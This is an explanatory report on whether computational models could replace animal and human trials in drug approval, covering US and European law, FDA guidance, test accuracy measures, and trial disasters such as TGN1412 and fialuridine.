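# Should computational models replace human and animal trials in drug approval?

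## What do animal and human trials do in drug approval, and what models could stand in for them?

Drug approval is a government regulator's decision to let a company sell a new medicine for a stated use. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews evidence the company gathers. Most of that evidence has traditionally come from animal experiments, followed by human trials. A computational model is a set of equations or a trained program that uses existing data to predict what an experiment would find. Regulators accept such predictions in place of some experiments, and people disagree about how much further the practice should go.

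A 2022 change in US law defined *nonclinical test* to cover tests outside human trials, whether they use animals, cells, chemistry or computers.

### One drug's path

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used artificial intelligence (AI) to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. In early laboratory work, reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) tested whether blocking TNIK helps. They tried the drug on human lung cells and then on mice whose lungs they had scarred with the chemical bleomycin. After two weeks of treatment, mice on the lowest dose had less than half the scarred area of untreated mice,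 and mice on the two higher doses had less than a quarter.

Results like these give a company a reason to go on, but the animal studies that regulators look for before a human trial are mostly about safety. The United States, the European Union and Japan share a list of these studies, which appears in FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010). The studies should show which organs the drug damages, at what dose, and whether the damage heals. Normally the developer doses two mammalian species, one of them not a rodent, for at least as long as people will take the drug in the trial. Two weeks of dosing in animals supports a human trial of up to two weeks. A trial of more than six months generally calls for six months in rodents and nine in the other species. Further tests cover the heart, the nervous system, breathing and damage to DNA.

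The developer uses these results to calculate the first human dose, following the steps in FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials*. The developer finds the highest dose that caused no observed harm in each species and converts it to a human equivalent, usually by body surface area. It then picks the most appropriate species, divides that species' human equivalent dose by a safety factor, and compares the result with the dose at which the drug is expected to start acting.

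Studies of cancer and reproductive harm follow a different timetable. Developers normally submit animal cancer studies with the application to sell the drug, and need them before a human trial only when there is a particular reason to worry. Men can join early trials before any separate fertility study, because the general toxicity studies already examine the reproductive organs. In the United States, studies of harm to the embryo can wait until just before Phase 3 if the women in earlier trials take precautions against pregnancy.

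To begin human trials in the United States, the developer files an investigational new drug application (IND) with FDA, whose reviewers have 30 days to let the trial start or put it on hold. *Step 3*, FDA's public guide to clinical research, describes the application and the trial phases. Rentosertib's early trials took place outside the United States but followed much the same sequence, beginning with a single injection of 100 micrograms. That is the most FDA allows in a "microdose" trial, where one short toxicity study in one species, usually a rodent, can be enough. Trials that give people more of the drug require more animal evidence.

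**Phase 1** trials usually enrol 20 to 100 people, often healthy, to study what the body does with the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In rentosertib's phase 1 trial, 78 healthy volunteers took the drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), either in single doses of 10 to 120 milligrams or daily for a week. Ren and colleagues found that half the drug left the blood in roughly seven to ten hours, and that a fatty meal cut its peak level by more than a third.

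**Phase 2** trials enrol up to several hundred patients to get a first look at whether the drug works and to help the developer settle on a dose. Insilico Medicine (2026) summarised its own Phase 2 trial, which split 71 patients in China among three dosing schedules and a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The gap is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, which covers drugs for the same disease, lists liver toxicity among the rare side effects.

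**Phase 3** trials test whether the drug benefits the people it is meant for. They usually enrol 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib. It plans to randomly assign 320 patients to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors will know who got which until the end. Results should come in late 2029 and approval, if all goes well, in September 2030.

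Most drugs that enter human trials do not make it through all three phases. According to FDA, about 70% move on after Phase 1, 33% after Phase 2 and 25–30% after Phase 3. Multiplying these rounded figures leaves six or seven drugs of every hundred. This is consistent with the failure rate of over 90% in *Modernizing Preclinical Drug Development* (2025), a review that attributes the failures largely to laboratory and animal results that did not carry over to people.

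Safety monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one user in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 26% when 300 people take the drug in trials and 95% when 3,000 do. A single case may still look like a coincidence.

### Two replacement questions

Replacing animal tests with models requires different evidence from replacing human trials. Animal tests support the decision to begin human trials, so a model that replaces them has to show that a first dose is reasonably safe and what doctors should watch for. Human trials supply the evidence of benefit and risk on which approval rests, so a model that replaces them has to show that the drug works, in whom, and with what side effects.

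The consequences of a mistake differ too. If a model wrongly clears a toxic drug for a first trial, the people in danger are a few dozen volunteers on low doses under close watch, and the trial will often expose the error. But no later experiment will catch the error if a model wrongly predicts that a drug works and the regulator approves it without a trial. Monitoring after sale can pick up a striking harm, but it is poor at detecting that a drug does nothing. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell a patient with lung fibrosis who gets worse on a useless pill from one who would have got worse anyway.

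For some harms, the animal result often goes straight into the approval decision with no human trial to check it. Cancer can take years to appear, and nobody would deliberately expose pregnancies to a drug to see what happens. The approval decision would therefore depend more on a model that replaced animal studies of these harms than on one that replaced a two-week toxicity study.

### The families of model

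A *QSAR model* (quantitative structure-activity relationship) uses a chemical's structure to predict its effects, such as whether it is likely to damage DNA. The model bases each prediction on how similar molecules behaved in past tests. It needs no sample of the drug, so chemists can run it on molecules that nobody has made yet.

A *PBPK model* (physiologically based pharmacokinetic model) is a set of equations that track a drug through the organs of the body. For an organ that does not break the drug down, a simple version is

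V × dC/dt = Q × (C_in − C/K)

Here V is the organ's volume, C the drug's concentration in it, Q the blood flow, C_in the concentration in the arriving blood, and K the ratio of the drug's concentration in tissue to that in blood at equilibrium. The left side is the rate at which the drug builds up in the organ, and the right side is inflow minus outflow. With one such equation per organ, plus terms for absorption and for breakdown in the liver, the model produces a curve of concentration over time. The modeller can then rerun it with a child's organ sizes, or with a second drug that blocks a liver enzyme. The model gives the amount of drug that reaches an organ, but not the drug's effect there.

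*Mechanistic disease models* use equations to describe the disease process itself, such as how fast scar tissue forms and which signals drive it. Pharmacologists call many of them quantitative systems pharmacology models. They take the drug's concentration at its target, often from a PBPK model, and predict a change in something a doctor could measure. They depend on how well biologists understand the disease, and biologists don't understand many diseases very well.

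*Statistical and machine-learning models* find patterns in past cases and don't require a theory of why those patterns hold. The inputs can be chemical structures, readings from cells or patients' records, and the output is usually a probability or a predicted measurement. Many current QSAR models are also machine-learning models.

A *virtual patient* is a set of model parameters, such as liver function, body weight and rate of scarring, that represents one possible patient. A modeller can generate thousands of virtual patients by varying the parameters within realistic limits. An *in silico trial* simulates treating them and predicts the spread of outcomes. A *digital twin*, as drug developers use the term, is based on a real trial participant. It uses measurements taken when the participant enters the trial to forecast how they would fare, usually without the new treatment. Researchers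 can then compare the forecast with what actually happened.

All of these can count as *new approach methodologies* (NAMs), the regulators' name for methods that can replace, reduce or refine animal testing. Besides computer models, the category includes cell assays, which expose human cells in a dish to the drug, and organ chips, small devices in which living cells sit in flowing fluid so that they behave more like an organ. In its draft guidance, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), FDA notes that it has accepted tests on reconstructed human skin in place of a mouse test for skin allergy. A NAM that replaces an animal test is therefore not necessarily a computer model.

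### Scoring a test

Any method that sorts drugs into toxic and safe, whether it uses dogs or software, can miss toxic drugs or flag safe ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of toxic drugs it flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe drugs it clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are toxic to people, and a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Toxic | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
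| Test raises an alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test clears the drug | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test catches 80 toxic drugs, misses 20, and raises 90 false alarms. A developer with a result wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is called its *predictive value*. Of the 170 drugs the test flags as toxic, 80 are toxic, so its positive predictive value is 47%. Of the 830 drugs it clears, 810 are safe, so its negative predictive value is 97.6%. A company that dropped every flagged drug would lose 90 usable candidates, more than half of those flagged.

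The 97.6% figure also makes the test look more effective than it is, because nine in ten candidates were safe before testing. The test reduces the share of toxic drugs among those going forward from 10% to 2.4%, which is still useful.

Predictive value shifts with the proportion of toxic drugs in the pile, even when the test stays the same. Write *p* for that proportion:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

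If only 10 of the 1,000 drugs were toxic, the same test would catch 8 and raise 99 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms would be right. If 500 were toxic, 89% of its alarms would be right, but only 82% of the drugs it cleared would be safe. A published accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which drugs went into the comparison. FDA recommends that developers who want to replace an established method compare the new method with it on all these measures. The scores a method needs depend on its *context of use*, the specific question its output will help answer.

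### Finding a drug and supplying evidence about it

Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, but not to replace its trials. One program ranked possible targets and another generated molecules. According to Ren and colleagues, it took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate ready for safety testing. The first promising molecules dissolved poorly, and liver preparations broke them down too fast. The team found these problems in laboratory tests and redesigned the molecules. An AI system that proposes drugs can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because each proposal has to pass every later test.

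The second use of a model is to submit its output to a regulator in place of a measurement. The prediction is then itself the evidence, and there may be no later test to expose an error in it. FDA's draft guidance covers only this use, not drug discovery.

Insilico also uses software that predicts clinical trial results when planning, but it is still running the Phase 3 trial. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional" and quotes the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that once a candidate exists, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company identified TNIK at the end of 2019. If approval comes on schedule in 2030, the stage that AI shortened will have taken about a seventh of the time since then.

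## What does the law require and permit now?

US law requires a developer to justify giving a new drug to people, but since December 2022 it has not required the evidence to include animal tests. FDA can still ask for them, and it needs human trials before it can approve a drug. Most of the change since 2022 has come through FDA advice on which animal studies developers can shorten, skip or replace.

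### The words Congress changed

Section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets the conditions for testing an unapproved drug in people. It used to require reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" adequate to justify the proposed trial. U.S. Congress' *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* (2022), the bill that the Senate passed in September 2022, replaced that phrase with "nonclinical tests". It made the same substitution for "animal" where the section asks for tables of data from earlier studies. Congress enacted these changes that December as section 3209 of a large spending law. The tests must still be adequate to justify the trial.

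A new subsection, 505(z), defines a nonclinical test as one conducted before or during human trials, either "in vitro, in silico, or in chemico" (in cells or tissue, in a computer, or by chemical reaction) or in a living non-human animal. The definition as enacted gives cell assays, organ chips, computer modelling, other methods such as bioprinted tissue, and animal tests as examples.

The act went a little further for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs already on sale. Their makers used to need animal studies unless FDA waived them. Now they need "an assessment of toxicity", which can be based entirely on laboratory comparisons with the original drug or on studies in people.

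The 2022 act includes animal tests in its list of acceptable methods, although people often describe it as a ban on animal testing. Species Unite's campaign page, *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*, more carefully says that the act ended a federal mandate dating from 1938. Congress did remove the wording behind that mandate. But if a developer has no other evidence to justify a first human dose, FDA can still put the trial on hold until the developer supplies an animal study. The page's complaint that FDA still requires animal testing is therefore compatible with the law.

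FDA could accept other methods even before the act. Its web page *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* lists guidance from 2015 on using cells and chemical assays to test whether a drug becomes harmful in sunlight. Guidance from 2018 covers computer predictions of whether impurities in a drug might damage DNA. The act removed a legal argument against using such methods more widely, but it did not settle which of them are good enough.

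### The requirement for trials in people

The 2022 act did not change section 505(d), which governs approval. FDA must refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". FDA's regulations define a clinical investigation as an experiment in which at least one human subject receives or uses a drug. An in silico trial has no human subjects, so it cannot meet the requirement by itself, however accurate it is.

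The regulations are more flexible about the comparison group. They accept groups such as patients on a placebo, patients on another drug, and a "historical control" of patients whose outcomes doctors recorded earlier. So the law does not rule out a trial in which real patients take the drug and a model helps supply the comparison, though whether that comparison is reliable is a scientific question.

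A 2002 rule makes an exception for drugs against threats such as anthrax or nerve agents, where deliberately exposing people would be unethical and natural cases are too rare to study. FDA can accept animal studies as the evidence that such a drug works, though developers still have to study its safety in people.

A 2026 FDA policy reduced the number of trials a developer normally needs, but the remaining one must still be an adequate and well-controlled trial in people. FDA has traditionally wanted two pivotal trials, the large trials on which an approval mainly rests. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would be the default, together with confirmatory evidence from other sources. Congress had already allowed this in 1997, and FDA had often approved drugs on this basis, especially for cancers and rare diseases.

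Computational models may, however, gain a larger supporting role. In draft guidance from 2023, FDA listed data on a drug's mechanism and results from relevant animal models among the things that can count as confirmatory evidence. A developer could plausibly offer a mechanistic disease model as confirmatory evidence too. The model would then support a human trial that had already shown a benefit, which is much easier than replacing one.

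### FDA's advice since 2025

On 10 April 2025, FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests. The agency planned to begin with monoclonal antibodies and move on to other biological drugs, then to conventional chemical drugs and treatments for public health emergencies. Its long-term aim was to make animal studies the exception. A year later, FDA assessed its progress in *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), known as the Year One report.

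In October 2025 FDA's drug centre put online *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, a list of situations in which it will accept a smaller animal programme. The list covers harms ranging from eye irritation to cancer. A developer can look up the type of drug and the type of harm to see whether FDA is open to fewer animals, fewer species, a shorter study or a different method. The list does not entitle developers to use these options, and they still have to discuss their plans with the reviewers, who decide case by case.

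On 2 December 2025, FDA issued draft guidance on monoclonal antibodies, the first large category on its roadmap. A monoclonal antibody is a protein that attaches to one target in the body, such as a molecule on the surface of an immune cell. Developers often test antibodies in monkeys because the target in a mouse or rat is too different for the drug to bind. For drugs that people would take long term for diseases other than cancer, FDA had long expected six months of dosing in primates. Under the draft, a three-month study is enough if the developer adds a risk assessment based on *weight of evidence*, a judgement that combines several kinds of data, none of which has to be sufficient alone. The data might include what biologists know about the target, results in human cells, experience with similar drugs, and computer models. In some cases the developer can limit primate testing to a short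 study or leave it out.

FDA expects this to save hundreds of primates a year. It says that a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or at most $7.2 million in total. Its sources for these figures are a 2009 paper and an online cost calculator from Emulate, which sells organ chips. Even then, the animals would account for only about 1% of the $650–750 million that FDA gives as the cost of developing an antibody, so developers may gain more from the months saved.

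The draft on cancer drugs followed in June 2026. It deals with biological drugs and with "conjugated" products, such as an antibody carrying a cell-killing chemical. FDA already accepted three months as the longest animal study for most drugs against advanced cancer, and the draft is mainly about when developers can drop or reduce that study too. The agency's online list gives the details:

- For antibodies that block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that tumours exploit to escape the immune system, a weight-of-evidence assessment can take the place of the three-month study. The same goes for a class of antibodies that pull immune T cells towards a tumour.
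- For an antibody carrying a well-understood toxic chemical, the developer can run the three-month study in rodents alone if that chemical causes most of the harm.
- If no animal species responds to the drug in a relevant way, an assessment can take the place of animal toxicology altogether.

FDA has reviewed many PD-1 antibodies and seen their effects in large numbers of patients, so another three months of testing in monkeys is unlikely to reveal much. FDA has no such record for the first antibody against an unfamiliar target.

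The drafts are also only recommendations, because FDA guidance does not bind developers or the agency. FDA can revise a draft before adopting it, and its web page still listed both of these as drafts in late November 2026, along with the March 2026 draft on how to validate new methods.

### The September 2026 rule and the bill behind it

For almost four years after the 2022 act, the FDA regulations that developers follow when preparing an IND still called for animal data. In a press release of 21 September 2026, FDA (2026) announced a rule that replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies" and adds a definition consistent with the statute. According to FDA, the rule removes language suggesting that animal tests are the only acceptable source of safety information. It does not prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence.

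The rule containing the new definition is not yet in force, although Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (October 2026) describes five parts of the regulations as if it were. FDA issued it as a "direct final rule", a fast procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. If FDA receives significant adverse comments, it must withdraw the rule and use the ordinary process, for which it has already published a matching proposal. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the rule can take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest, according to *FDA Wants to Drop "Animal" from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026), by the campaign group Rise for Animals. As of 5 December, FDA had announced neither a withdrawal nor a confirmation.

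Congress may order the same change through the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The text that the House committee prepared in June would give FDA a year to publish a rule replacing "animal" with "nonclinical" in 21 named provisions and any others that need it. The rule would take effect immediately. One of the named provisions concerns over-the-counter medicines and lies outside the five parts that Nexithon lists. Klock and Werner (2025), of the law firm Holland & Knight, point out that a recent funding law already requires FDA to consider alternatives to animal tests for these medicines.

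The Senate passed its version of the bill unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed its own on 20 July 2026. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can go to the president, and by early December 2026 they had not done so. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* lapsed this way after the Senate passed it in the previous Congress.

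Nothing in the bill obliges a developer to use any particular testing method, though supporters have described it as more powerful than that. Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter's bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026) reports that it "would ensure drug developers use more effective testing methods". The bill would make the new wording harder to reverse, since a later FDA could undo its own rule but not an act of Congress. That has some practical value because the agency's leadership keeps changing. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the September rule, is leaving, and RAPS's newsletter *This Week at FDA* reports that Sara Brenner will take over for a second time.

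### Are non-animal methods now the default?

The Year One report says that FDA has made "human-centric methods the new regulatory default". If these methods were the default, a developer who planned a standard animal study would have to explain why a human-based method would not be adequate.

The report bases the claim on the March 2026 draft about validating new methods. According to the report, developers used to have to prove that an alternative was acceptable, and now have to show that it meets published principles. Published criteria make a validation study easier to plan, but the developer of a new method still has to validate it, while someone proposing a standard rat or dog study does not have to validate the animal model first. FDA was more cautious in its press release on the draft, describing a commitment to "moving away from" animal testing as the default.

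The September announcement does not support the claim either. In it, Diamantas endorsed animal studies wherever they are still appropriate, and alternatives if they are "validated" and can supply the necessary evidence. Rise for Animals, which wants animal testing to end, objects that this wording presumes animal tests are suitable but requires proof that other methods are. The group interprets FDA's position as the opposite of what the Year One report says.

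The claim is fair for a few kinds of harm. FDA reviewers now use tests on cells and tissue as their standard for eye irritation and skin allergy, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA draft guidance operationalizes animal testing phaseout*. For most of the studies that use many animals, no alternative can yet serve as the default. According to the Year One report itself, validated alternatives do not yet exist for chronic toxicity (harm from months of dosing) or developmental toxicity (harm to an embryo or fetus). A developer with a new chemical drug for long-term use would still normally start from the international list of animal studies.

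The report also grades the agency's work generously elsewhere. It counts an open-access database of toxicity results as "achieved" because a foundation has been laid, then lists setting up the database as a next step. It says that more than a million horseshoe crabs will be saved each year because FDA now lets manufacturers use a synthetic reagent instead of crab blood to check drugs for bacterial toxins. But manufacturers can still use the blood, and the report says elsewhere that most of the crabs survive the bleeding. The report also lists as an achievement the first AI tool that FDA formally endorsed for use in drug development, but this tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies from trial patients and does not replace an animal test.

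### Studies dropped and studies replaced

A fall in animal use does not show that models are doing the work animals used to do. FDA's online list includes several quite different ways of avoiding an animal study:

| What happens to the animal study | Example | What FDA relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skips it | Separate single-dose toxicity study of a chemical drug | Dose-ranging studies already done in animals |
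| The developer uses fewer or different animals | Two-year cancer study in mice | Six-month study in genetically modified mice |
| An assessment replaces it | Two-year cancer study in rats | Weight of evidence |
| A cell or tissue test replaces it | Eye irritation | Reconstructed human cornea tissue |
| A computer model contributes to the answer | Risk of a dangerous heart rhythm | A prediction model qualified for that purpose |

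Many entries belong in the first three rows. For example, FDA does not expect repeat-dose toxicity studies for radioactive imaging agents given in microdoses, or standard cancer studies for most biological drugs. Reviewers have concluded that they would learn little from these experiments, so no model has to predict the results.

Most of the direct replacements on the list are cell and tissue tests. Apart from a few past cases, computer models play a small part. The list mentions the model for heart rhythm, and describes statistical modelling of drug levels in people as having the "potential" to replace some animal studies when choosing a first dose. For seizures, it notes only that computer or cell methods "could hypothetically be developed". The list somewhat understates the use of computer models because it leaves out impurities, one of the areas where FDA has accepted computer predictions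 for longest.

Weight-of-evidence assessments are harder to classify because a model may supply an important part of the evidence or none of it. The largest savings that FDA claims, in antibody studies and in cancer studies that can use more than 1,000 animals per drug, come from such assessments. For example, a developer might skip the two-year rat study because the drug does not damage DNA, shorter studies found no suspicious growth in any organ, and people born without the drug's target do not get more cancer. That evidence comes mainly from earlier experiments, some of them on animals, and from knowledge of human genetics.

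No one can yet estimate how much animal testing models have replaced. FDA plans to start tracking animal use across drug programmes, but the Year One report doesn't count the animals saved. It cites a review of 15 years of submissions to the drug centre, in which 49% of the new approach methodologies were computer methods and 44% were cell or tissue methods. These percentages don't show how many animal studies were replaced, because developers can submit a model alongside a full set of animal studies, as FDA has encouraged them to do while it gains experience. The database that accompanied the September rule has 25 worked examples from public review files, which is too few to estimate the share replaced but enough to show that reviewers use this kind of evidence.

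### Europe, Britain and the international guidelines

European Union law is stricter than US law in one respect. Directive 2010/63/EU, which covers all scientific use of animals, forbids an animal experiment if EU legislation recognises another way to obtain the result, whereas US drug law allows developers to use non-animal methods but never requires them to. The directive also sets the complete replacement of animals as its final goal, to be reached as soon as science allows. But its ban applies only after the authorities have recognised an alternative, so it has little effect on testing for chronic or developmental toxicity. EU medicines law still requires toxicology data, and for those harms the data mostly come from animals.

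British law similarly requires researchers to use a satisfactory non-animal method wherever possible. In November 2025 the government added a strategy with target dates, though these do not change what the British regulator must accept. The government aims to end animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy, where good alternatives already exist, by the end of 2026. By 2030 it aims to reduce the use of dogs and primates in studies of how a drug moves through the body. PBPK models predict this movement, so the 2030 target may depend more on computation than anything in FDA's drafts does.

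Companies usually want to sell a drug in several markets, so they plan one set of animal studies for all of them. They work from the guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on what to ask for. The list of safety studies that rentosertib's developer would have followed is one of these guidelines. Several of the guidelines already allow other methods. The one on reproductive harm describes how developers can use alternative assays, and the one on cancer permits a weight-of-evidence assessment in place of the two-year rat study.

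The ICH guideline on biological drugs, however, still describes six-month animal studies for products that people will take long term. FDA asks for three months in its antibody draft. If another regulator holds to the guideline, a company that takes up FDA's offer still has to run the six-month study, and no monkeys are saved. The Year One report acknowledges that developers must satisfy the most conservative regulator in their target markets. In July 2025 FDA held a workshop to compare approaches with European, German, Japanese and Australian officials. FDA describes the result as global alignment on strategy, but the participants did not adopt a common three-month standard.

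## How well do animal tests predict harm and benefit in people?

A regulator that lets a developer skip an animal study loses whatever the study would have revealed about the drug's effects in people. That could be a lot or almost nothing, depending on the drug and the harm. Three trials that seriously injured volunteers show how animal evidence can fail, and larger comparisons of animal and human results give some idea of how often it does.

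### Three trials that went wrong

**TGN1412** was a monoclonal antibody that attached to CD28, a molecule on the immune system's T cells. CD28 normally helps activate T cells that have already recognised a threat, but TGN1412 could activate them by itself. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis by mainly multiplying the T cells that restrain the immune system. In *TGN1412*, Attarwala (2010) reports that monkeys given 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks stayed well, although their blood showed a moderate rise in some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other.

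On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London each received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of the antibody, a five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. Within 90 minutes their immune systems were releasing huge quantities of cytokines. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who took over the men's care, reports that all six were critically ill within 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, after 4 to 21 days in intensive care. FDA's Year One report incorrectly gives the stay as "months" for some of them.

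Researchers later found a species difference that probably explains the reaction. In people, CD28 is present on effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and quickly release inflammatory cytokines when reactivated. The monkeys' effector memory T cells lack CD28, so TGN1412 could not set off the cells that caused the cytokine storm in people. The monkeys had looked suitable because the drug bound to CD28 elsewhere in their immune systems. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, argues that the tail of the antibody also contributed, so the difference in CD28 may not be the full explanation.

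The test failed mainly because of the species used, but the choice of dose made the failure dangerous. Under FDA's conversion by body surface area, the monkeys' dose corresponds to about 16 milligrams per kilogram in a person. Dividing by the usual safety factor of ten gives 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, so the standard calculation would have allowed a dose 16 times larger than the one that nearly killed the volunteers. A calculation that starts from the highest harmless dose in animals cannot protect people if the drug harms them through a mechanism the animals lack. Staff also infused the men ten minutes apart, and the first was already showing symptoms when the last received the drug, according to Attarwala. If they had waited a day after the first infusion, they would probably have injured one man instead of six.

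In 1993, 15 patients began a planned six-month course of **fialuridine**, a drug for hepatitis B. For eight weeks the results were promising and side effects were few. By week 13 the investigators had stopped the trial, and seven patients developed liver failure. Five died and two survived with liver transplants. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of laboratory tests for liver damage, reports that mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had shown no liver injury at doses up to 1,000 times higher. Attarwala puts the margin at 100 times.

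Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA, and cells insert it into the DNA of their mitochondria, the structures that supply their energy. Peltz and Glenn explain in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that human mitochondria may take in the drug through a transporter that mouse mitochondria lack. Their team reproduced the liver failure in mice whose livers contained human cells. In laboratory cultures, human liver cells were at least 20 times more sensitive to the drug than rat cells.

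The length of treatment also mattered, since short trials in people missed the danger too. Five patients who took fialuridine for less than four weeks showed no toxicity, and an earlier study that treated 43 patients for two or four weeks caused no concern at first. After the deaths, researchers gave the drug to woodchucks infected with a hepatitis virus and saw weight loss and damaged mitochondria from about the twelfth week. An animal test could therefore have revealed the harm, but only in an unusual species and over several months.

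People disagreed about whether someone had misread the animal data. An FDA task force found no sign of liver toxicity in them. FDA had refused to release the full data, but Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reviewed the task force's summary and called the same studies "strongly indicative of liver toxicity". A National Institutes of Health panel judged the deaths "an unavoidable accident" (BioCentury, *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU*, 1994), and the Institute of Medicine agreed the following year. The later experiments on liver cells make a species difference the most likely explanation, but they don't settle whether anyone overlooked a warning.

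**BIA 10-2474** blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. The Portuguese company Bial was developing it for conditions including pain. Animals of several species had taken much larger doses for their weight without the brain injury that people later suffered. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, 2016) reports that 84 healthy volunteers in France had taken the drug without a severe reaction, in single doses of up to 100 milligrams or repeated doses of up to 20 milligrams. In January 2016, six more began taking 50 milligrams a day. One fell ill on the fifth day and later died, with bleeding and damage deep in the brain. At least two others had lasting problems with memory or balance.

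The clearest fault in this trial was the dosing. An expert committee appointed by France's drug regulator concluded that 50 milligrams was 10 to 40 times the dose needed to block the enzyme FAAH completely. Above that needed dose, the drug could do little more to FAAH but could still affect other proteins. Van Esbroeck and colleagues (2017) later found that it blocked several other enzymes in human cells, which a more selective FAAH drug did not affect. Staff also gave the other five volunteers another dose the morning after the first man went to hospital. No one has shown exactly how the drug injured the brain, so it is uncertain whether the animals were biologically unsuitable or received the wrong tests.

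### How often animals and people show the same harm

Disasters are a poor guide to a test's usual accuracy, because nobody writes case reports about drugs that behaved as expected. The best-known attempt to measure accuracy across many drugs is *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson and colleagues, 2000). The researchers asked 12 companies about 150 drugs that had harmed people during clinical development, and checked whether animal studies had shown damage to the same organ or system. Animal studies had shown such damage for 71% of the 221 harms. Rodents alone matched 43% and non-rodents alone 63%, which supports testing in two species. Of the harms that appeared in animals, 94% first appeared in studies of a month or less, which supports FDA's view that some longer studies add little.

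The 71% figure is an estimate of sensitivity. The survey included only drugs that had harmed people, so it cannot show how often animal tests wrongly predict harm.

In *Current Nonclinical Testing Paradigm Enables Safe Entry to First-In-Human Clinical Trials*, Monticello and colleagues (2017) used company records on 182 drugs to compare animal findings with Phase 1 results, organ system by organ system. Animal tests detected 48% of the harms seen in people (sensitivity) and showed no harm in 84% of the cases where people had none (specificity). A harm found in animals also appeared in people 43% of the time, and when animals showed no harm, people showed none 86% of the time. They concluded that a clean animal result "strongly predicts" a clean human one.

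Bailey, Thew and Balls (2014) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology and Drug Safety*. They analysed records on 2,366 drugs and found that drugs that harmed rats, mice or rabbits were often much more likely to harm people, though the strength of the link varied enormously. The absence of harm in those animals was very weak evidence that a drug would not harm people.

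Monticello's colleagues worked for drug companies, while Bailey's co-authors led organisations that want to end or replace animal testing. The two groups had different interests, but their results for animal tests that found no harm are closer than their conclusions suggest. Monticello's four percentages are consistent with people showing a harm in about 20% of the comparisons. Always predicting "no harm" would then have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 86% when the animal tests had found no harm.

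Bailey and his co-authors measured this improvement directly, with a likelihood ratio:

specificity / (1 − sensitivity)

This ratio is the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that a drug is safe. A ratio of 1 would mean that the test added nothing. Monticello's figures give 0.84 / 0.52, or about 1.6, and Bailey's team found typical ratios only a little above 1. Monticello's group reported how likely a drug is to be safe after a clean animal test, while Bailey's team measured how much the test itself added to that likelihood. The second measure matters more when deciding whether to drop the test.

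Both analyses probably underestimate how much harm animal tests detect, because they cover only drugs that had already reached people. Developers drop many compounds that badly harm animals, and those that would also have harmed people never enter the comparison. In the first section's example, a test caught 80 of 100 toxic drugs. If developers dropped 60 of those 80, only 20 flagged drugs would go on to human trials, alongside the 20 that the test missed. Anyone studying the trials would then calculate a sensitivity of 50% instead of the true 80%. No one can correct for this precisely without testing the rejected compounds in people.

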